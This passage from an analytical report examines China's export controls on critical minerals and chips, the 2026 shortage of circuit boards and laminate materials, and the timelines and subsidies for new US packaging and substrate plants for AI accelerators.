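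Gallium is well suited to smuggling because a tonne is worth $580,000 at the 2025 price but takes up only about 170 litres, roughly a bathtub, and a chipmaker can use metal from any refiner that meets its purity standard. Kumar and Kotasthane (2026) conclude in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* that the controls moved prices but did not give China lasting leverage over the United States.

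In November 2025 China suspended the ban for a year, and it has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, about two weeks after the wider trade truce expires. China still requires export licences and bans sales to the American military, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a translated Voice of America story.

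### Rare earths and magnets, 2025

In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. China makes about 90% of the world's rare earth magnets. According to the Commission, it approved only about a quarter of licence applications between April and June. Ford temporarily closed a plant in Chicago within two months of the requirement, and other factories in the United States, Europe and Japan also stopped. Some defence suppliers held only a few months' stock, and China warned foreign companies that they risked losing their supply if they built up larger stocks.

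Buyers had almost no other suppliers. MP Materials, which runs the American rare earth mine at Mountain Pass, stopped sending oxides to China but could refine only about half of its own output. The Defense Department promised the company at least $110 per kilogram for its main magnet metals, a quarter more than the price in China. Global Times, citing figures from the consultancy Argus, reports that outside China the price of yttrium rose about 140-fold at one point, and the prices of dysprosium and terbium rose four- to fivefold.

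In October 2025 China added five more elements to its export controls and required licences even for foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths accounted for more than 0.1% of their value. China was responding to a new American rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month, and each side then suspended its new rule for a year. China kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April.

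This is the clearest success for Chinese leverage among the four cases. Washington set aside an export control within weeks of issuing it, though tariffs were part of the same bargain, so the magnets may not have been the only reason.

### Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia is a Dutch company, owned by China's Wingtech, that makes cheap chips for cars and electronics. The head of its Chinese business said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* that Nexperia's wafers came from Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its shipments left from a packaging and test plant in Dongguan, in southern China. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government restricted Wingtech's control of the company on security grounds. Days later China barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. Within four weeks Honda had halted a factory in Mexico for lack of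 chips.

China began exempting chips for civilian use in November, after the Trump–Xi meeting. By then Nexperia's Dutch managers had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the company had split in two. The Chinese half had the company's largest packaging plant but no wafers to package, and the European half could not use the plant for the wafers it had.

Nexperia China replaced the European wafers with Chinese ones and reached trial production in July and August 2026. The company says this took 330 days, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026), a count that starts at about the date of the Dutch order. The company has an interest in sounding recovered, and in September it still expected to need until the end of the year to supply its three main product lines from within China. The European half of Nexperia could turn to plants in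 Malaysia and the Philippines. The dispute continues, and *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from its owner and three other defendants.

Of the four cases, this one is the most similar to that of accelerators. Chips designed and mostly made in Europe were stuck because the last stage of production was in China. An American or Taiwanese company that makes AI boards in a Chinese plant is exposed in the same way, whoever owns the plant. The case also shows that a factory can take nearly a year to replace even simple chips.

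### The Commission's argument about boards

Of the two bans the Commission describes, the targeted one would stop American companies, wherever they operate, from buying HDI boards made in China. Barring sales to Nvidia, for instance, could slow the building of AI data centres in the United States and abroad, and might make non-American hardware more attractive. Buyers could switch suppliers, but this would take time because each board is made for one product.

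The Commission thinks a broad ban on boards would be much harder to carry out. It argues that bare boards sold directly to the United States give China little leverage, because American factories use few of them and could buy them elsewhere. It expects any disruption to be "localized and short-lived". Most Chinese boards reach America inside finished electronics, so Chinese officials would have to check where goods were going across the country's whole electronics industry. China has many board makers, often foreign-owned, which makes evasion easier and invites complaints from other governments. China would also lose one of its largest markets if a ban stopped electronics exports to the United States.

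The chapter is inconsistent on the first of these points. Its key findings include a warning that losing Chinese boards "would likely shut down U.S. electronics manufacturing across multiple sectors", including defence and aviation. The two passages may refer to different bans, since the finding could include boards that arrive with components already mounted. But the milder passage also relies on a weak measure, the value of the boards American producers use, which was 0.1% of GDP based on 2017 output. The same chapter describes how a shortage of chips, many costing a few dollars, led North American carmakers to cut production by over 4.3 million vehicles in 2021 and 2022.

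### How the argument compares with the cases

The table sets HDI boards beside the goods in the three recent cases. The second row is a judgement.

| | Gallium | Rare earth magnets | Nexperia's chips | HDI boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's share | 99% of primary metal | 90% | About 70% of the company's shipments | 67% |
| Could a buyer use another maker's product? | Yes, if pure enough | Often, after testing | Often, after testing | Only after new tooling and approval |
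| First harm | Higher prices | Factories stopped within two months | Factory stopped within four weeks | No ban so far |

China's share of HDI boards is the lowest of the four, so there are more factories elsewhere. But buyers would find it harder to get around a ban than they did with gallium. A trader can relabel a drum of metal and sell it to anyone, whereas server boards are custom-made, so the factory knows, or can easily find out, whose product it is making. The Commission's worry about tracing boards through thousands of electronics firms applies much less to a ban on a few named customers than to a broad one. Similarly, in the Nexperia case, China stopped one company's goods at the plants that finished them.

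Enforcement has also tightened since the Commission wrote. In June 2026 China's commerce ministry added whistleblower channels, reporting rules and penalties for evasion to its controls on minerals and dual-use goods, according to *China tightens export controls on strategic minerals with new whistleblower system* (Gao, 2026). A month earlier, Chinese authorities detained two employees of Japan's Fuji Electric over an alleged attempt to take rare earth products abroad, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*.

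A targeted ban would be far cheaper for China. If Chinese plants made slightly over half of the boards sold for AI and high-performance computing in 2024, the sales at risk were around $3 billion, or about 2% of China's electronics exports to the United States that year. Not all of these boards go to American companies, and although AI board sales have grown quickly since then, they are still far smaller than those exports. The loss would fall heavily on a few firms, such as Victory Giant, that depend on one large customer.

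The board shortage of 2026 strengthens the case that a targeted ban would hurt. The Commission assumed that American factories could replace Chinese bare boards with boards from elsewhere. But if the shortage lasts as long as the Global Electronics Association forecasts, board factories outside China will have little spare capacity for new customers. A ban would also cost China less during a shortage, because its board makers could use the idle lines to supply other customers once those customers had approved them. But high prices are funding new factories in other countries, so this leverage is probably near its peak and should weaken as they open.

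China would still have to expect a response. Its board makers depend on Japanese copper foil, and its chip factories depend on foreign machines and servicing. The magnet dispute ended with both governments suspending rules, and a board dispute could end the same way. But a few months without boards would delay data centres even if the two sides then reached a deal.

### What China controls now

China does not appear to have any export control aimed at ordinary circuit boards or laminates. The Commission's list of Chinese controls from 2023 to October 2025 includes minerals, magnets, batteries and related technologies, but no boards. China Briefing's *Dual Use Item and Technology Catalogue 2025vs2026 Comparison* (2026) describes changes to the list of goods that need a dual-use licence, such as revised entries for storage tanks and drug precursors. The catalogue is long and could contain a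 narrow entry for some specialised military board, but the industry would hardly have missed a control on the boards in AI servers.

China could add a control quickly because its export control law allows temporary controls, lasting up to two years, on goods not on the control list.

The newest Chinese proposal covers technology instead of goods. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The restricted group includes design technologies for 2.5D and 3D AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). CoWoS is a 2.5D method, and a 3D chip stacks dies on top of each other. Companies could still export restricted technologies with approval, and the draft exempts anything already public through open-source release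 or academic papers.

A technology control stops the transfer of know-how such as designs, process recipes and licences. It does not stop shipments of goods, so the proposed entry would not keep packages or boards from leaving China. It would also have little effect on American designers, because Nvidia, AMD and TSMC developed their own 2.5D methods. It would matter more to foreign companies that want to license Chinese designs, or to Chinese companies that want to do such design work abroad. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) notes that the catalogue does not explain how officials decide on restricted items.

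The same tool would matter more if China applied it to board making, because Chinese-owned board plants in Thailand and Malaysia depend on engineers and process knowledge from China. China has already restricted the export of rare earth and battery technology. In 2022 it proposed controls on technology for making solar wafers, then dropped them. The Commission took this as a sign that competitive industries are harder to control. The October draft includes solar wafer technology again.

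## The 2026 shortage of circuit boards and their materials

Many buyers could not get circuit boards in 2026, even though no government had cut off the supply. AI companies were willing to pay far more than before, so the year is a test of how quickly factories can increase output when customers will pay more.

### From higher prices to rationing

Board prices started climbing in late 2025 and jumped the following spring. Pan, Mo and Jin reported for Reuters that Goldman Sachs estimated prices rose by as much as 40% from March to April 2026, and that cloud companies would accept further increases. Other outlets, including Fox Business in *Tech prices could rise as Iran conflict disrupts electronics supply chain*, repeated the figure, but its only source is Goldman's note. The US producer price index for bare boards is better evidence because a government agency compiles it. It rose 45% in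 the year to July, according to Axios' *Price pain point* (2026), though it covers only what American factories charge.

Delivery times also lengthened. A director at Broadcom, which designs AI chips, said in April that boards took six months to arrive instead of six weeks, according to TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards*. In early June, *AI demand strains PCB supply chains, lead times stretch past 20 weeks* (Wang, 2026) described shortages spreading from chips and packaging to boards. In July a large Chinese maker of AI boards told customers that orders placed after the 10th would not arrive before 2028, according to Didrik Bech, a board member of the circuit board supplier Confidee, in Evertiq's *AI data centres are consuming PCBs* (2026).

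The longest reported wait, 30 months, made headlines in late October after one unnamed board maker told Nikkei Asia that it applied to some orders. A week earlier, Unimicron's chairman, S.C. Chien, had given the same figure as the wait for production equipment. In an alert on 18 November, the Global Electronics Association gave a much shorter wait of 16 to 20 weeks or more for boards with many layers. Both estimates for boards could be accurate if regular customers with reserved capacity wait months while newcomers wait years.

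Orders have grown much faster than shipments. The association says orders rose 56.1% in the year to September while shipments rose 13.3%, according to Evertiq. If the two were equal a year earlier, factories were taking about 138 orders for every 100 they shipped. Some of those orders are probably duplicates, because anxious buyers place the same order with several factories, and the association advises against such double-booking.

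The September figures may also cover only North America, since the association's June statistics for that region, reported by I-Connect007, show similar growth in shipments (12%) and 149 orders for every 100 shipped. If the September figures do cover only North America, they can be compared with the American price index, and output rose by about 0.3% for each 1% rise in price. The increase was smaller if the association counts shipments in dollars, because higher prices would then account for part of the growth. But North American factories make few of the world's boards, and most of the new capacity is in Asia.

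By the second half of the year, paying more no longer guaranteed delivery. Bech said factories would not quote a fixed price for 2027 because they learned the cost of their materials only when they arrived. NCAB, another board supplier, said in PCIM's *Keeping your supply chain moving* that the main problem was now the availability of materials rather than their price.

Most of these warnings come from companies that sell boards or from their association, and sellers gain if customers order early and accept higher prices. Acer's chairman, Jason Chen, has accused memory makers of talking up their own shortage for this reason. The price index and buyers' complaints are therefore more convincing than the sellers' forecasts, including the association's view that the shortage will last at least through the first half of 2027, with no meaningful relief before the middle of 2028.

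### How much the war added

The war with Iran began in late February 2026, according to The Next Web's *The Iran war is hitting the AI supply chain where it hurts*, so the war cannot explain the first price rises. On 20 January, DIGITIMES reported that a fibreglass shortage had led laminate makers to ban changes to orders. By late March it was reporting six-month waits for laminate, and quotas.

In early April an Iranian strike on the Jubail petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia stopped production at SABIC. The company makes about 70% of the world's high-purity polyphenylene ether (PPE), a resin used in the low-loss laminates that AI servers need. Pan and colleagues also cite an executive at Daeduck Electronics, a South Korean board maker, who said the wait for materials such as epoxy resin had grown from three weeks to 15. Copper foil prices had risen by as much as 30% since January, and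 the increase had accelerated in March.

Copper alone could not have caused the April jump. Victory Giant says copper makes up around 60% of a board maker's raw material costs, so a 30% rise in the copper price would add at most 18% to the materials bill and less to the price of a board. The war also increased demand, because manufacturers rushed to secure materials from March onwards. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of these effects.

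Later evidence suggests that AI had already started the shortage and the war sped it up. DIGITIMES's *Kingboard raises CCL prices again as AI demand tightens PCB material supply* (2026) attributed another round of laminate price rises in July to AI servers and high-performance computing. In October Canon, the Japanese maker of cameras and medical equipment, said that prices for its oil-based materials had stopped rising but that it still could not buy enough boards.

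The resin stoppage is also the closest thing in 2026 to a sudden supply cut-off. In August Axios could not establish whether the plant was running again. If laminate makers had held no stocks and had no alternative resin, losing 70% of supply would have cut production of the laminates that use it by about the same proportion. Board shipments were still growing in September. Many of those boards are made without PPE, so total shipments could have grown even if output of low-loss laminate fell, but a collapse lasting months would have been hard to miss. Stocks, other resin makers, changed recipes or an unannounced restart could each explain why no such collapse was visible.

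### Why new board factories are not enough

The association estimates that companies have put at least $10 billion into new board plants in South-East Asia over the past three years, and at least as much in China. The new plants need the same scarce inputs as the old ones. The real limits on supply are glass fibre, resin, copper foil and production equipment, according to the alert as described in 财联社's *美国行业协会预警* (2026), a Chinese news report. Bech says plants that have moved to Thailand often still buy their raw materials from China.

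| Input | Companies that matter most | Expansion under way | When it could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo | Expanding its capacity | Several years |
| Glass cloth in general | Five to seven large makers | Few details public | Late 2027 at the earliest (Bech); 2028 (Starteam Global and Würth Elektronik) |
| Very smooth copper foil | Mitsui Kinzoku and other Japanese makers | Mitsui Kinzoku plant in Malaysia | April 2031 |
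| PPE resin | SABIC | Restart after the strike | Unclear in August 2026 |
| Laminate | Kingboard, Doosan, Panasonic, Ventec | Ventec plant in Thailand; Doosan base planned there; 92 billion yen of AI-related investment by Panasonic | Ventec opened in October 2026; no dates given for the others |
| Production equipment | Specialised makers, many of them Japanese | Few details public | Up to 30 months after ordering |
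| Build-up film | Ajinomoto | Few details public | Supply about 20% short in 2027 (Chien) |

Glass cloth has the fewest alternatives. TechRadar puts Nittobo's share of the low-expansion cloth used in advanced substrates at roughly 90%. The Taiwanese estimate that Japanese companies together hold over 70% probably covers a wider range of cloth. Chien expects supply of low-expansion cloth and laminate to fall about 20% short of demand in 2027, as with build-up film. Unimicron has visited Japanese suppliers with its customers more than ten times to secure increased production of glass cloth, substrate materials and equipment, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *Unimicron's Japan Supply Race* (2026).

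Copper foil may still be scarce when the association expects the shortage to ease. Goldman Sachs projects that supply of the smoothest grades will fall 28% short of demand in 2026, 39% in 2027 and 38% in 2028, according to TSTRONIC's *The AI revolution and PCB availability*. If the projection is right, ordinary boards might become easier to buy in mid-2028 while the best AI boards stay scarce. TSTRONIC, which has a commercial interest in board supply, says new furnaces and production lines take 18 to 30 months to start up.

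Equipment delays matter most for factories not yet started. Chien said that more than 80% of equipment was taking longer to arrive, and that the wait had more than doubled for over a fifth of it. A machine ordered in October 2026 with a 30-month wait would arrive in April 2029, so any relief in 2028 would have to come mainly from plants that already have or have ordered their machines. Drills are a smaller worry, but Evertiq reports that the supply of tungsten carbide used to make them is also under pressure, and China's restrictions on tungsten exports to Japan could make that worse.

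Suppliers have reason to expand slowly, because a glass furnace or foil plant takes years to pay back its cost and demand could fall before then. The association says governments should design any support so that new plants can survive a fall in demand in 2027, and Bech also thinks some slowdown is possible that year. A leading laminate maker plans to triple its capacity by 2028 and says its orders already run through 2030, but customers can cancel orders more easily than a supplier can close a factory.

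Despite high prices, Unimicron is closing its board factory in Geldern, Germany, and another European board maker, Kubatronik, has filed for insolvency. The research firm Yole expects the market for boards with 18 or more layers to grow 15.7% a year through 2031, and the market for boards with four to six layers to grow only 2.3% a year. A factory that cannot make complex boards may therefore pay more for materials without gaining much of the new business.

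### Who went without

Board makers earn more from AI servers, whose boards have many more layers, and some have turned away other work. The market researcher in4ma reported in July that some manufacturers had told existing customers they would stop making standard boards. Large AI buyers have also bought into the supply chain. In September Amazon took a stake of about $48 million in Gold Circuit Electronics, a Taiwanese board maker.

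A modest shortage can become a large one for everybody else. Yole estimates that AI-grade boards and materials make up around 30% of the market. Suppose laminate supply in 2027 is 20% below demand, as Chien expects, and AI buyers get everything they want. Out of 100 units demanded, 80 are available and AI takes 30. The other buyers, who wanted 70, get 50, which is a shortfall of 29%. (The example treats a share of the market as a share of laminate, which is only roughly right.)

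PC makers, including HP and Dell, have had trouble getting circuit boards even though they are selling fewer machines. An executive at an American PC company said it was "still struggling to secure enough PCB supplies", although shipments could fall again in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers*. Global PC shipments fell 20.1% in the third quarter, mainly because memory had become expensive and distributors were selling stock they had bought earlier in the year.

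Canon expected production delays to cost its medical business about 90 billion yen ($580 million) in sales in 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *キヤノン1〜9月期、純利益12％増の2464億円 医療機器の部材不足で通期予想下げ* (2026). Its earlier estimate was about 45 billion yen, because of a troubled change of production system and a fire at a supplier. It doubled that estimate after it could not get enough boards and components from August, so this shortage accounts for roughly half of the total. Canon expected production to return to normal no earlier than the second quarter of 2027, and 张 reports that it plans to raise prices that year.

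Canon could get enough memory by paying more, but it could not solve the circuit-board shortage that way in time. 日本時事新聞 reports that higher memory prices cut Canon's third-quarter operating profit by 19.8 billion yen, but that the company had secured all the memory it needed for the year.

Losses are harder to measure for carmakers and defence companies. The association says the largest cloud companies are reserving supply and pushing these buyers to the back of the queue, and Bech says the buyers' orders usually cannot match the margins on AI work. Confidee's defence orders rose 119% in the first half of 2026, which shows strong demand, but the figure doesn't show whether the boards arrived. The association wants governments to give priority to defence, aerospace, medical and critical infrastructure orders. Such a rule would probably put some AI customers behind other buyers for the first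 time.

### Whether accelerators were late

There is little public evidence that missing boards delayed accelerators in 2026. The clearest board-related delay was to Nvidia's Kyber rack, reportedly because its midplane was hard to make rather than because materials were lacking. A six-month wait for boards delays a server only if its designer failed to order six months ahead. The memory shortage also limited how many accelerators could be built, so board makers may have needed only to supply enough boards for that number. Substrates are a more likely cause of lost output, since TSMC's Jun He named both substrates and memory as bottlenecks in August.

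AI companies kept their supply partly by outbidding other buyers. If China barred sales to named American companies, those companies could outbid others only for boards made outside China.

By a rough calculation, replacing all the AI boards made in China would take the equivalent of half the production that other countries now devote to other kinds of board. This assumes that China makes 55 of every 100 units in the world's board market, and that AI boards account for 30 of the 100, with a little over half of them made in China. China would then make about 16 units of AI boards, and other countries would make about 14, along with 31 units of other boards. Many of the factories making those other boards cannot make boards with dozens of layers. A ban on only a few American customers would affect fewer than 16 units, and those customers could probably outbid other buyers for suitable capacity.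 They would still have to wait for approval of each new board, and for foil and glass cloth that were already short.

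## Plants under construction: time, cost and subsidy

Most of the new American plants for accelerator parts will package chips or memory. Very few will make substrates or circuit boards, which ran short in 2026. The table covers the main projects. Companies supplied most of the costs and dates. The targets for Absolics and the board maker TTM are from 2025 and may have changed.

| Project | Part | Cost, announced and current | Direct federal award | Announced | First output | Planned size | Customers |
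|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | Advanced packaging and testing | $2bn, now $12bn | Up to $407m | Nov 2023 | Early 2028 | 93,000 m² of cleanroom | Apple, Nvidia, TSMC |
| TSMC, Phoenix, Arizona | CoWoS and 3D packaging | Part of a $265bn campus | None for packaging alone | March 2025 | Before 2029 | Two plants, with more intended | AMD expects to be among the first |
| SK hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) packaging | $3.87bn | Up to $458m | April 2024 | Second half of 2028 | No volume given | None named |
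| Intel, Rio Rancho, New Mexico | 3D packaging | $3.5bn | Up to $500m | May 2021 | Opened Jan 2024 | No volume given | Intel; Google reportedly |
| Absolics, Covington, Georgia | Glass substrates | $473m | Up to $75m | Oct 2021 | 2026 (target) | 11,000 m² building | None confirmed |
| TTM, Syracuse, New York | Very dense HDI boards | $100m–130m | $30m | Nov 2023 | 2026 (target) | About 400 jobs | Defence companies |
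| TTM, Eau Claire, Wisconsin | Boards for data centres | No budget announced | None announced | July 2025 | No date | 70,000 m² building | None named |

Direct awards cover about 3% of Amkor's current budget, 12% of SK hynix's, 14% of Intel's, 16% of Absolics's and at least 23% of TTM's in Syracuse. The US government later exchanged much of Intel's company-wide award for stock, so not all of it remains a grant. These percentages exclude tax credits, which can be worth far more.

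### How Amkor's plan grew

Amkor is the largest outsourced packaging firm headquartered in the United States. It planned to spend about $2 billion on the Arizona plant and employ about 2,000 people (Jue, 2024, *Amkor Signs Preliminary Memorandum of Terms with U.S Dept. of Commerce*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses the award programme, lists $1.7 billion of expected capital spending.

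Some accounts start from a lower figure, such as the $1.6 billion in Tom's Hardware's *Amkor and TSMC team up for advanced packaging in the U.S*, which also lists 200,000 square metres of cleanroom (factory space with filtered air). Both numbers match those Amkor published for a plant in Bac Ninh, Vietnam, and probably belong to that project, so $2 billion is the better starting point.

When Amkor broke ground in October 2025, the budget had reached $7 billion, with over 750,000 square feet of cleanroom and up to 3,000 jobs planned, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *Amkor Technology Breaks Ground on New Semiconductor Advanced Packaging and Test Campus* (2025). In September 2026 Amkor raised the budget again, to about $12 billion. It said customers had already committed to more space than the 33,000 square metres in the first phase. A second phase of 60,000 square metres should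 start in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029.

Much of the increase pays for a larger plant, but the cost per square metre also rose. The first row below uses a cleanroom figure from an Arizona congressman's letter to the Commerce Department supporting Amkor's application (Office of Rep. Stanton, 2024). The last column assumes that all the spending qualifies for the federal tax credit.

| Plan | Budget | Cleanroom | Budget per m² | Direct award as share | Tax credit rate | Possible public share |
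|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | $2bn | 46,000 m² | $43,000 | 20% | 25% | 45% |
| October 2025 | $7bn | 70,000 m² | $100,000 | 6% | 35% | 41% |
| September 2026 | $12bn | 93,000 m² | $129,000 | 3% | 35% | 38% |

The cost per square metre has tripled. Packaging AI chips requires more expensive machines than packaging phone chips, which could explain part of the rise. The first budget may also have covered only some of the cleanroom space described in the letter. Amkor's announcements do not separate building costs from machine costs, so it is impossible to tell from them how much of the rise is due to American construction costs.

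The public share comes from a simple sum:

public share = direct award ÷ budget + credit rate × share of spending that qualifies

For Amkor's $7 billion plan, the $407 million direct award plus a tax credit of 35% of the budget comes to $2.86 billion, almost exactly the "up to $2.85 billion" in total incentives that some reports give. State and local help would be extra. At that budget, the tax credit is worth six times as much as the direct award, and it grows as Amkor spends more.

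Amkor may not get the tax credit for the whole campus. The credit excludes projects whose construction begins after 31 December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, and the second phase starts a year later. Amkor could argue that the campus is one project, begun in 2025. If the tax authorities disagreed, public money would cover about 16% of the $12 billion instead of 38%, assuming the first phase cost about $4.3 billion, in proportion to its floor area.

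### Who has promised to use it

TSMC and Amkor first agreed in 2024 to work together to bring two TSMC packaging methods to Arizona: CoWoS and a simpler one that Apple uses in phones. They were still negotiating in April 2026, when TSMC's Kevin Zhang told Reuters there were "still some moving parts" (Nellis, Cherney and Lee, 2026, *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029*).

On 16 June TSMC and Amkor announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor. *TSMC and Amkor Technology Announce Long Term Partnership to Accelerate Advanced Packaging* (Nenni, 2026) reproduces the announcement. The companies will also coordinate their expansion plans, according to LaPedus's *TSMC, Amkor Form Packaging/Test Partnership*.

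TSMC's agreement with Amkor could save chip designers time. TSMC can take an order for a finished package, make the dies in Phoenix and pass some of the packaging to Amkor, whose site is in a suburb of the city. But the companies call the deal a "collaboration framework" and announced no volumes, prices or minimum purchases. They also did not say which versions of CoWoS Amkor would offer. This matters to Nvidia because Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, and a line set up only for the all-silicon version could not package it.

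Nvidia made a firmer commitment in July, when it agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging and testing in the United States (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). That is 3.7 times the direct federal award. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia makes a gross profit of about $25,600 on each B200, so the payment equals its gross profit on about 59,000 accelerators. Nvidia would presumably get the money back as packaging services. A company short of packaging has good reason to finance a plant without government help, although Amkor might have built this one in Asia without federal subsidy.

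The number of accelerators the plant will package is harder to estimate. Stanton's letter says the original $2 billion plan had capacity to test and add solder bumps to 40,000 wafers a month, and to package 7.3 million chips a month. If the same wafers went through both steps, each would yield about 180 packages. A wafer holds only about 60 dies the size of Blackwell's, enough for 30 accelerators if every die worked. The original plan was evidently for smaller chips, which is consistent with Apple being the first customer. Later announcements give the plant's floor area but not how it will be divided between phone chips and accelerators.

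Amkor's schedule leaves little slack. The company expects to finish its first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, more than four years after it announced the project. At TSMC's second Arizona wafer factory, volume production will start about two years after the structure is finished, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). A packaging line needs fewer steps than a wafer factory, so first output six to nine months after the building is finished is plausible. Full output will probably take longer, since customers have to qualify each product on the new line.

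### The round trip to Taiwan

TSMC's Phoenix factory makes Blackwell dies in volume, but nobody in the United States can yet package them with CoWoS. In early July 2026, TSMC was sending all the factory's chips to Taiwan for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware. Later that month, the factory produced its first dies for the GB300, a newer Blackwell product. Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that these also had to go to Taiwan.

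This had almost certainly not changed by early December. TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona was still in early construction, according to GeekRadar, and Amkor's building was at least six months from completion. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports that TSMC again promised packaging on the site when it broke ground on another wafer factory on 4 December. But TSMC did not say which packaging lines would handle which chips, or when.

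Sending the wafers to Taiwan costs little. A box of 25 holds about three kilograms of silicon and, at the 40% to 70% yields Epoch AI assumes, enough working dies for 300 to 525 accelerators. But a blockade or earthquake that stopped Taiwan's packaging lines would also strand the dies from Arizona. Making the dies in Phoenix still protects customers against the loss of a Taiwanese wafer factory and adds to a wafer supply that was tight in 2026.

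Zhang's target for TSMC's own CoWoS line in Arizona is "before 2029". TSMC has not reported the line's cost separately from the rest of the campus. The campus total rose by $100 billion in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), which counts 12 wafer and packaging plants. President Trump put the total at $365 billion at the December ceremony, but TSMC told Reuters it was still $265 billion.

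Memory needs a separate plant, and SK hynix began foundation work on one in Indiana in April 2026. It aims to mass-produce two future types of HBM there in the second half of 2028. An accelerator with American-made dies, American packaging and American-packaged memory cannot be built until all of these plants are open, which on present schedules means late 2028 at the earliest. A delay at any of them would push that date back. Tom's Hardware points out that Blackwell, and probably the first Rubin products, will have reached the end of their lives by then.

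Intel could shorten the wait for some customers. Its New Mexico plant already packages Intel's own stacked chips at scale, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than three million of its accelerators in 2028. But Intel also packages chips in Malaysia, so the work for Google may not be done in America. Nvidia did not include Intel in its July list of manufacturing partners, and moving an existing accelerator from CoWoS to Intel's method would require redesigning the package.

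### Why server assembly moved first

In April 2025 Nvidia said that server plants run by Foxconn (the trading name of Hon Hai) and Wistron in Texas would take 12 to 15 months to reach mass production (TechPowerUp, *News Posts matching #Arizona*), which meant between April and July 2026. In early July Tom's Hardware described both plants as still on the way, but three weeks later Saleem wrote that Foxconn had already built its Houston base and Wistron had set up its line. Even if the server plants were a few months late, they were well over a year ahead of the packaging plants.

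Assembly is easier to move because the difficult parts arrive finished. Workers fit boards, power supplies and cooling into trays, slide the trays into racks and test them. If a tray fails, they can open it and replace the faulty part. Nobody can repair a failed package, so a manufacturer has to prove that a new packaging line works before using it for real products. Substrate and board factories also need plating baths, chemical waste treatment and months of adjustment before their layers line up.

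Freight costs are another reason to assemble racks near the customer. A finished Blackwell rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, much of it metal. The packages inside are light and valuable enough to ship anywhere by air, so moving a substrate factory closer to an American data centre would save little on freight.

Fast progress in assembly can make the whole supply chain look more American than it is. Nvidia plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. Tom's Hardware notes that this figure is the value of the finished systems, not spending on factories, and that assembly accounts for most of it. A server assembled in Houston counts at its full value even if its memory, substrates and boards are imported.

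### What the new plants will still import

Amkor and TSMC will need package substrates in Arizona, and most large substrates come from Taiwan and Japan. SK hynix plans to stack and package memory in Indiana, but the memory dies will come from South Korea, so the plant would have none to stack if production there stopped.

Absolics could fill part of the substrate gap. It replaces the usual core of glass cloth and resin with a solid sheet of glass, which is flatter and can expand at a rate closer to silicon's. That would reduce warping, and because the core would not need low-expansion glass cloth, it could also ease the shortage of that cloth. But glass can crack when drilled or cut, and customers would have to test a new kind of substrate with their most expensive packages. The wiring layers above the core would probably still need build-up film from Japan.

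TTM's Syracuse plant is for defence work, so it will supply few boards for AI servers. The Wisconsin site is meant to serve data centres, but TTM bought it as a building to equip later. Some equipment takes up to 30 months to arrive, so the last machines could arrive as late as mid-2029, and TTM would then need time to qualify its boards.

The domestic supply of materials is fragile. For example, the only American plant still making copper foil for circuit boards, Camden Copper in South Carolina, nearly closed before its current owner took it over. A foil plant dissolves copper in acid, plates it onto a slowly turning metal drum and peels it off as a continuous sheet.

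The foil maker has few local customers, and many of them make boards only in small batches. A foil plant has to run its drums steadily to cover its costs, so it needs either more board makers nearby or exports that can compete with Asian foil. New board factories would help the Camden plant, but not at once, because a factory buys little foil until its own customers have approved its boards. Support for board makers could therefore come too late to help the foil supplier they will need.

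A country can have a board plant and a copper foil plant and still be unable to make an AI server board from domestic materials. AI boards need very smooth foil, which comes mostly from Japanese companies. If the plant in Camden, South Carolina, could not make this grade, TTM would have to import foil for its Wisconsin boards even if Camden had spare capacity. The boards also need laminate, whose glass cloth and low-loss resin are scarce.

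### How the pace compares with Asia

The closest comparison for the speed of Amkor's Arizona project is the company's plant in Bac Ninh, Vietnam, which it announced in November 2021 and opened 23 months later, in October 2023. In Arizona, Amkor took 23 months to get from the announcement to the groundbreaking.

The cost comparison is much less reliable. The Vietnamese plan of $1.6 billion for 200,000 square metres comes to $8,000 per square metre, about a sixteenth of the latest Arizona figure. But the Vietnamese plant opened with simpler packages, and its budget probably leaves out much of the equipment that a CoWoS line would need. The gap is therefore very weak evidence of how much the cost of the same plant would differ between the two countries.

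Malaysia is a better guide for substrates. The Austrian company AT&S announced a plant there in June 2021, budgeted at €1.7 billion, and opened it about two and a half years later, in January 2024. AT&S already knew how to make substrates in volume, whereas an American newcomer would have to learn the process as well as build the factory.

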